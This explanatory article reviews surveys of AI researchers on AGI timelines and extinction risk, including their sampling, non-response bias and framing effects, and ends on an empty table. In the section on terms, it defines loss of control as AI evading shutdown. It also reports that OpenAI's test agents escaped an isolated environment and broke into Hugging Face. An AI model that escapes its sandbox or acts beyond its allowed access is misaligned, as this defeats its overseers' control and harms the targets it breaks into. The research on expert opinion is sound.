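# How academic computer scientists view AGI risk and whether it should drive government action

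## The people asked and the questions put to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build it. University computer scientists disagree about whether it would endanger humanity, how soon it could arrive and what governments should do in the meantime. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the field's future since at least 2009. The rest of the evidence comes from polls of professors, interviews, academic papers, open letters and testimony.

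### Terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. Under one, a system qualifies if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Under another, it has to match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

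Survey designers have mostly avoided the term "artificial general intelligence". Müller and Bostrom, who polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016; reposted 2025), left it out of their questionnaire because it would have tied the survey to particular groups and opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead and defined it as machine intelligence that can do most of the jobs people do "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

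Later surveys kept the term HLMI but set a higher bar for it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, redefined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used the same wording in 2022 and 2023. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave most respondents an intermediate definition, under which machines collectively beat the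 median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks.

These differences can affect forecasts. "Every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, so a professor could consistently expect AGI in the cognitive sense within a decade and HLMI much later. The definitions are also easy to confuse. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models and checked by humans, attach the less demanding 2012 definition to answers that researchers gave in 2023 about the stricter one.

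AGI risk is the possibility that AGI, or AI beyond it, causes human extinction or another catastrophe on a civilisational scale. For example, a terrorist group could use such a system to design a virus and kill a large part of the world's population with it. Existential risk is narrower and means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to remove would count, even though humanity survived. The AI Impacts surveys combine the two outcomes in one question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 defence of the method, that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents give is for literal extinction.

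Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. The usual example is a powerful system with badly specified goals that gets around every attempt to shut it down. A much smaller event of the same general kind happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment reached the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI only worked out afterwards what had happened. Some researchers expect control to become harder with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Safety measures could then have too little time to catch up.

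Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and labour exploitation. A standard example is hiring software that has learned to rate women lower.

### Three separate questions

A single scale from worried to relaxed cannot capture a researcher's answers to three separate questions: whether the risk from AGI is plausible, whether it is near, and whether it should drive government action. Some hypothetical professors illustrate why.

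A roboticist thinks AGI is at least sixty years away, but she wants governments to license large AI systems now because she takes the danger seriously and has watched international agreements take decades.

A theorist puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and thinks AGI could come within ten years. He opposes a pause in development because he thinks only the careful developers would obey it.

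A vision researcher expects AGI in the early 2030s, thinks it will be safe, and wants the government to pay for retraining workers but otherwise not intervene.

A linguist who works on translation software regards talk of extinction as science fiction, but she wants strict laws on automated hiring and face recognition. A pollster who asked only whether governments should regulate AI would count her with the roboticist, and a newspaper could then report that both professors were alarmed about AGI.

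None of these people is being inconsistent, because getting from a forecast to a policy takes further beliefs about whether a given measure would work, what it would cost and whether governments can be trusted with it. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still weigh security against innovation differently. But forecasts and policy views do influence each other. The same report describes policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A person's answer about timing is therefore weak evidence of their views on AI policy. "Government action" is also a loose phrase that covers anything from funding safety research to banning a line of work, and a professor can easily favour one and reject the other.

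### Who counts as an academic computer scientist

Academic computer scientists can be defined simply as people who do research or teach in computing at a university, but they are often hard to separate from company researchers. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who also worked for Google until 2023. Roger Grosse has held posts at both Toronto and Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Doctoral students write a large share of the papers and may be working at a company a year later. Company researchers also publish at academic conferences and review for them.

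Most surveys have this problem because they select people by their publications, not their employers. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the participants who agreed to be named, but not their affiliations. Grosse is on the list, as are Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, which suggests that many were students or recent graduates. Phrases like "AI researchers believe" therefore describe a mixed group, only some of whom are professors.

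### Who is invited and who replies

Researchers have studied authors at AI conferences more than any other group. The field publishes mainly at conferences, so a list of recent authors includes nearly all of its active researchers. Pollsters can also survey professors listed on the staff pages of highly ranked departments. This excludes students and company employees, but it includes people who work on databases or compilers and may not follow AI closely. In 2023 one such poll got answers from 216 computer science professors.

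AI safety specialists work full time on preventing catastrophe. They know the arguments better than most, and they mostly chose the job because they already took the risk seriously, so their average opinion is a poor guide to the profession's. Signatories of open letters are even more self-selected. A letter shows how many people were willing to sign a particular text, but not how many read it and declined.

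A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws the people it invites, and the choice of list can determine much of the result. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, examined the sample that Müller and Bostrom had used. Of their 170 respondents, 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people (42 per cent), had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a small specialism whose members work on building general systems. This group also had the highest response rate.

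That last detail is an example of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom are worried about AGI. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers and 10 per cent of the others reply, the survey collects 100 worried answers and 50 unworried ones. The response rate is 15 per cent, and the profession appears to be two-thirds worried when it is evenly split.

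The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 per cent. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the emails could not be delivered, and 2,778 people responded. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers are not much concerned about AI risk, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

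The survey team tried to avoid drawing mainly people already concerned about AI risk. According to AI Impacts, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents could receive $50. About 95 per cent of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so the questions on extinction did not drive many people away. The team also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer on extinction as everybody else.

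This is decent evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result. It cannot fully answer the objection, because the sceptics might have thought about the subject, found it silly and deleted the email. In 2024 Grace offered non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, too few to settle the question either way. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked the consequences they expected from such research.

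Low response is normal for surveys of this type. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that suggests a response rate of around 10 per cent for mailings to more than 20,000 people, and AI Impacts points to a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers with a rate of 4 per cent. Still, 85 per cent of the people invited did not respond, and response rates varied between groups. In its online account of the work, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the invited group as a whole. The results may therefore underrepresent the views of senior professors.

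A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. In 2023, half of the respondents who got the HLMI question gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the probability at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The two formats are equivalent ways to describe a forecast, but Grace and colleagues report that the 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first and 34 years away with the second. The HLMI question is about all tasks. Asking instead about the automation of all occupations changed the answer by roughly seventy years, but the surrounding questions also differed, and people may have understood the two things differently.

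Estimates of the probability of disaster can shift even more depending on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then estimated the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. AI Impacts doubts that researchers' answers would shift so far, and notes that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the question on AI researchers.

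### The AI winters

Computer scientists have a particular reason to distrust forecasts about their own field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said two years later that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By the early 1970s both had clearly underestimated the difficulty by a wide margin, and funding agencies turned sceptical and pressed researchers for useful applications. Funding returned in the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project set ten-year goals that included casual conversation with a machine. The project missed them, and confidence collapsed again towards the end of the decade.

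People in the field call these slumps AI winters. Researchers came out of the second one with a reputation for empty promises, and through the 1990s many of them avoided the phrase "human-level" for fear of sounding like dreamers. They earned back respect by working on narrow problems such as speech recognition, where anyone could check the results. A professor who trained in those years may associate predicted dates for AGI with the claims that once lost colleagues their grants. Sarma and colleagues also note that forecasters have tended to put human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, though the data behind that finding are thin.

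Expertise in building AI systems does not make researchers experts in predicting them, and few have tried to become so. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive.

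## Surveys that ask how likely and how soon

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title held by a small number of senior researchers. He asked when they thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

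Etzioni was attacking Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, particularly its use of expert surveys. In the main one, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5 per cent who had picked one of the last two answers in his own survey could not be worried about it.

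Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that he had not asked anybody about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned, even though he is one of the computer scientists best known for worrying about AI. They saw no conflict between the two sets of data, since someone who expects human-level machines in 30 years has to tick "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. They wrote that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, and that by his logic people should ignore climate change too.

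Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on the logic, because predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't tell us whether it will be dangerous. But their own evidence of danger was thin. They reported that more than half of the respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 people from that list had replied, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes milder than extinction. One result in Etzioni's data does support him, since the 20 Fellows who answered "never" presumably don't worry about superintelligence.

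Etzioni's short response appeared below theirs. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and left their remaining differences to be resolved over time. Getting better data would require asking one large group of researchers both how soon AGI might arrive and how bad its effects could be, which Grace's team at AI Impacts began doing the same year.

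### How the AI Impacts surveys work

In 2016 and 2022 the team wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and got 352 and 738 respondents. In October 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and got 2,778 respondents. Authors from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (about 10 per cent) replied. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents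 the year before.

Most of the method has stayed the same since 2016. The team writes to each author individually, announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents, at a total cost of roughly $100,000 in 2023. Before launching, AI Impacts has trial respondents talk aloud as they answer, to learn how they interpret the questions.

Each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire, and most questions go to between 5 and 50 per cent of the sample. This lets the team ask more questions and measure framing effects by putting two wordings of the same question to two random groups. The design has also confused some readers, who noticed that only about a quarter of respondents had answered a particular question about extinction and assumed that everyone else had skipped it. The others had answered a different version. On average, 96 per cent of the people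 who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The extinction question has three versions. In the general one, respondents estimate the probability that "future AI advances" will cause extinction or disempowerment. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

All respondents also get a separate question about long-run outcomes. They are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

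### When researchers expect HLMI

The date newspapers quote from these surveys is the year by which HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of existing, according to the average forecast. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a curve through each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50 per cent. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and 2042 becomes the headline date, even though one of them thinks HLMI will almost certainly exist by then and another thinks it very unlikely.

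Experts' forecasts vary widely. The blog Slate Star Codex noted that in the 2016 survey data, several experts were practically certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2035, while others put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 20 per cent or less.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
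| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(For 2022, Grace and colleagues give 2060 in their later journal paper.)

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved about twelve years earlier, and over the fourteen months after that it moved another five. Portfolio describes the whole change as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in respondents' forecasts.

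It is unclear how much the respondents had learned between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and researchers expected these only one year earlier on average in 2023 than in 2022. ChatGPT may have changed the mood more than it changed detailed expectations, but the task dates also had much less room to move, because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three surveys, researchers gave later dates than they had in 2016.

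The gap between the two date columns is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these forecasts. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job they would still be unable to do for another 56 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences in how the questions were set up. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that hardest case may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations. The team could test this by shuffling the order of the questions. Until someone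 does, a writer who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 leaves out the other answer that the same research community gave to nearly the same question.

In the 2023 round, respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, which gives a third, indirect way to estimate the date. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for all occupations, which is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously.

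HLMI is a lower bar than the superintelligence Etzioni asked about, and most respondents do not expect superintelligence to follow quickly from HLMI. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance that it would exist within thirty. On recursive self-improvement, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

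Even the December 2024 answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent also thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll suggests that the 2024 figures could be out of date, but it cannot show that the profession's forecast has moved from 2042 to the late 2020s, because the sample was small and included contributors to preprints, and the poll used a definition that is easier to meet than HLMI.

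### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

In December 2024 the median answer to the general extinction question was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio. The mean across all 1,489 answers to the three versions of the question was 18.2 per cent. Fifty-one per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

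The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 80 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 10, and the mean is the total, 163, divided by nine, or about 18. If the last answer were 30 instead of 80, the mean would drop to about 13 and the median would still be 10. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a larger difference for the same question in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary respondent thinks, and a headline such as "AI researchers see an 18 per cent chance of doom" describes the views of few researchers.

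The median answer doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, though the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent rose by only around four percentage points. That share was 47 per cent in 2023 on the general question, and about the same across the three versions together. In 2024 it was 51 per cent. The median jumped because people answer questions like this in round numbers, and many say either 5 or 10.

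In 2023, the version of the question about AI causing extinction because people cannot control it had a median answer of 10 per cent, while the general version, about AI causing extinction for any reason, had a median of 5. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason, but different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. This framing effect is modest for these surveys, but it is as large as the change in the general version's median over the following year.

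Respondents were less worried when they had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes. In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent, even though they were asked to assume that HLMI would exist. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is close to the argument that Dafoe and Russell had accused Etzioni of passing over. Fifty-four per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Of the respondents asked about other people's concerns about future AI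 risk, 55 per cent said these were to a large extent or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can think both that a serious problem exists and that most people who talk about it are wrong about it.

Other surveys of researchers have found somewhat less concern. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

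### What a 10 per cent response rate leaves open

If a survey invites 1,000 researchers, 100 reply, and 51 of those put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the views of the other 900 are unknown. The true share giving 10 per cent or more could be anywhere from 51 in 1,000 (about 5 per cent), if all 900 would have given a lower number, to 951 in 1,000 (about 95 per cent), if none would have. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the people who did not reply.

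Nobody believes either extreme, so it helps to work out how much response rates would have to differ between "concerned" researchers and the rest for the survey to be misleading. Researchers count as concerned here if they put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and the overall response rate is held at 10 per cent.

| True share of concerned researchers | Response rate among the concerned | Response rate among the rest | Ratio |
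|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 40% | 13% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 20% | 7% | 3 |
| 10% | 51% | 5% | 9 |

If only one in ten researchers were concerned, it seems very unlikely that the survey would have got this result, because those researchers would have to be nine times as likely to reply as everybody else, and half of them would have to answer an email about "the future of AI progress". A ratio of 1.6 would be quite ordinary. AI Impacts found in 2023 that women took part at about 66 per cent of the average rate, which implies that men were roughly 1.6 times as likely to take part as women. If opinion affected response rates as much as gender does, the true share of concerned researchers would be around 40 per cent.

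Researchers' opinions about AI could affect whether they answer the survey more than their gender does, because those opinions directly affect whether they think it is worth their time. AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking that they don't, some better than others.

One reason to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to reply is that the invitation was vague, so most recipients didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. About 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some recipients would have recognised the senders, though. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about extinction. Each combination drew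 a response rate of 8 to 9 per cent before further reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, not who they were, and a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptical ones without changing the total.

The evidence that AI safety specialists did not dominate the sample is much stronger. In 2023 only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety specialists would presumably say so. On the five-outcome question, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If that group included the entire 10.3 per cent, removing them would lower the share to 53 per cent and leave the median unchanged. The same subtraction would lower the 2024 figure from 51 to about 45 per cent, if the specialists'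 share had stayed the same. A truly self-selected group answered quite differently. More than two years after the 2023 survey, the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk was asked a slightly altered version of the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

Bias from sceptics not responding is harder to rule out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thinks such reasons might explain up to 10 per cent of non-responses, though she doubts the share is that high. She argues that even 10 per cent would matter little, and the arithmetic supports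 this. If 10 per cent of non-respondents were all unconcerned and the rest resembled the respondents, the 2024 figure would fall from 51 to about 46 per cent.

People who took their first degree in Asia, however, were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond in 2023. Those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median risk, so their under-representation biases the results towards later dates and lower risk.

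The true share seems much more likely to be between a third and a half than 5 per cent or 95 per cent, but this is a judgement that the data do not prove. The small rise in concern between 2023 and 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the response rate fell from 15 per cent to 10 per cent and a slightly different mix of respondents could have produced the rise. AI Impacts has suggested a better test, which is to pay some of the invited researchers much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

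### Objections to the wording and to the forecasts

Dietterich objected to the wording of some questions, which told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. He argued that not every AI researcher accepts this assumption, and that under it almost any result could support alarming conclusions. His objection is fair for the five-outcome question, but the three extinction questions make no such assumption and produced similar or higher numbers. Grace gave a more general answer, telling Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

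Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism", and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. AI Impacts partly concedes the vagueness and warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand for the results, because some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates, because the version of the question that specified loss of control had the highest median.

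Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, worried instead about who was invited. The six venues do not include the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES, where researchers concentrate on present harms. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had done herself. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave for extremely bad outcomes, which eases the second concern. Her objection about the ethics conferences stands, because all six venues are for technical AI research and the similarity between the old and new ones is weak evidence about ethics conferences.

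Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team gains nothing by pleasing donors, and that much of the money goes on payments meant to reduce bias. Readers who distrust the team can at least check the wording of the questions, which has hardly changed since 2016.

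Respondents might write "5 per cent" simply to mean "hardly any chance". AI Impacts answers that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally round it to 0 or 1. It would also be strange if all the fives stood for tiny numbers while the many answers of 10, 25 and 50 per cent were sincere. These are fairly good reasons to think respondents meant 5 per cent, but they don't show whether anyone has a sound basis for choosing 5 over 1 or 20.

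Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to defend their numbers. Grace also questions the forecasts' reliability. She writes that they vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that people should treat the results as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the surveys show this is false. Second, governments rely on some guess about the future whether they regulate a technology or leave it alone, and the guesses of many well-informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

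The first reason holds up well, because it requires only that the answers be sincere. The second requires AI researchers to be better forecasters than the alternatives, and the evidence for that is less favourable. In 2022 Karger and colleagues put a related question to 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Grace and colleagues report that their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while AI experts in the same study said 3 per cent. The question covered only literal extinction, so both figures should be lower than those in the AI Impacts surveys. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording cannot explain the eightfold difference between them. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on events within a few years, such as elections and wars, and no one has a track record of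 predicting human extinction.

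## Surveys that ask what worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3 per cent named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey that December, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. The surveys ran a few months apart, so a change of mood is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Most of it arises because the UCL survey asked what worried researchers most, while the AI Impacts survey asked how likely such an outcome was.

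### The University College London survey

Nobody keeps a list of all AI researchers, so O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, built one from the preprint site arXiv. They found 165,226 authors on 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language). They emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and sent two reminders. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses. The team thinks it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

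Seventy-seven per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 71 per cent had a doctorate, so the sample is mostly academic. It extends beyond computer science because the list also included people from other sciences who use AI and social scientists who study it. The questionnaire was available only in English. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States and 8 per cent in China.

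The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and went through the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137. The main coder describes the work in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

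The table gives the eight most common worries, followed by the five categories closest to AGI risk.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
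| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Roughly 126 people named existential risk, which ranked sixteenth, behind hype. Even the most common worry accounted for only about a tenth of the answers.

The 3 per cent figure depends heavily on how the coders categorised answers. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety, and an answer about more capable AI eventually disempowering humans under disempowerment, although the AI Impacts surveys count disempowerment together with extinction. The last five rows of the table add up to 12 per cent. That total is too high in some ways, since one answer can appear in two rows and some answers under "advanced AI" don't seem to express worry ("I think the most interesting one is AGI").

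In another way, 12 per cent could be too low. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would presumably have gone under "malicious use". That category also included one respondent who explicitly dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse gave specific examples, so there is no way to tell how many were thinking of mass murder and how many were thinking of students cheating in exams.

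Respondents' main worries varied somewhat with their views of AGI. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

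### Researchers and the public

The UCL team expected researchers and the public to see AI very differently, and tested this using questions from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The two groups did differ widely on benefits. Only 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

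The public and researchers gave surprisingly similar answers about harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers. The comparison is rough because one survey was global and the other British, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

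The same researchers also answered the open-ended question, so the list can be used to check those answers. Use of data without consent was among their top three concerns when they could tick it. When they had to come up with a single worry themselves, 4 per cent wrote about privacy and about 1 per cent about the data used to train AI. Many of them evidently care about data without putting it first, and the same could be true of extinction.

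More researchers may see serious risks than the UCL figure on risks and benefits suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), which grouped people by how they rated both risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, saw both as high, compared with 21 per cent of the public. A researcher in that group could truthfully tell UCL that the benefits outweigh the risks and still think the risks are high.

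### The dispute over method

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey, whose first results came out in 2025, and argues that its own method is better in most important respects. It objects that UCL's response rate was 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own survey. It also objects that UCL reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not make clear how it chose whom to survey, and discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

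| | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
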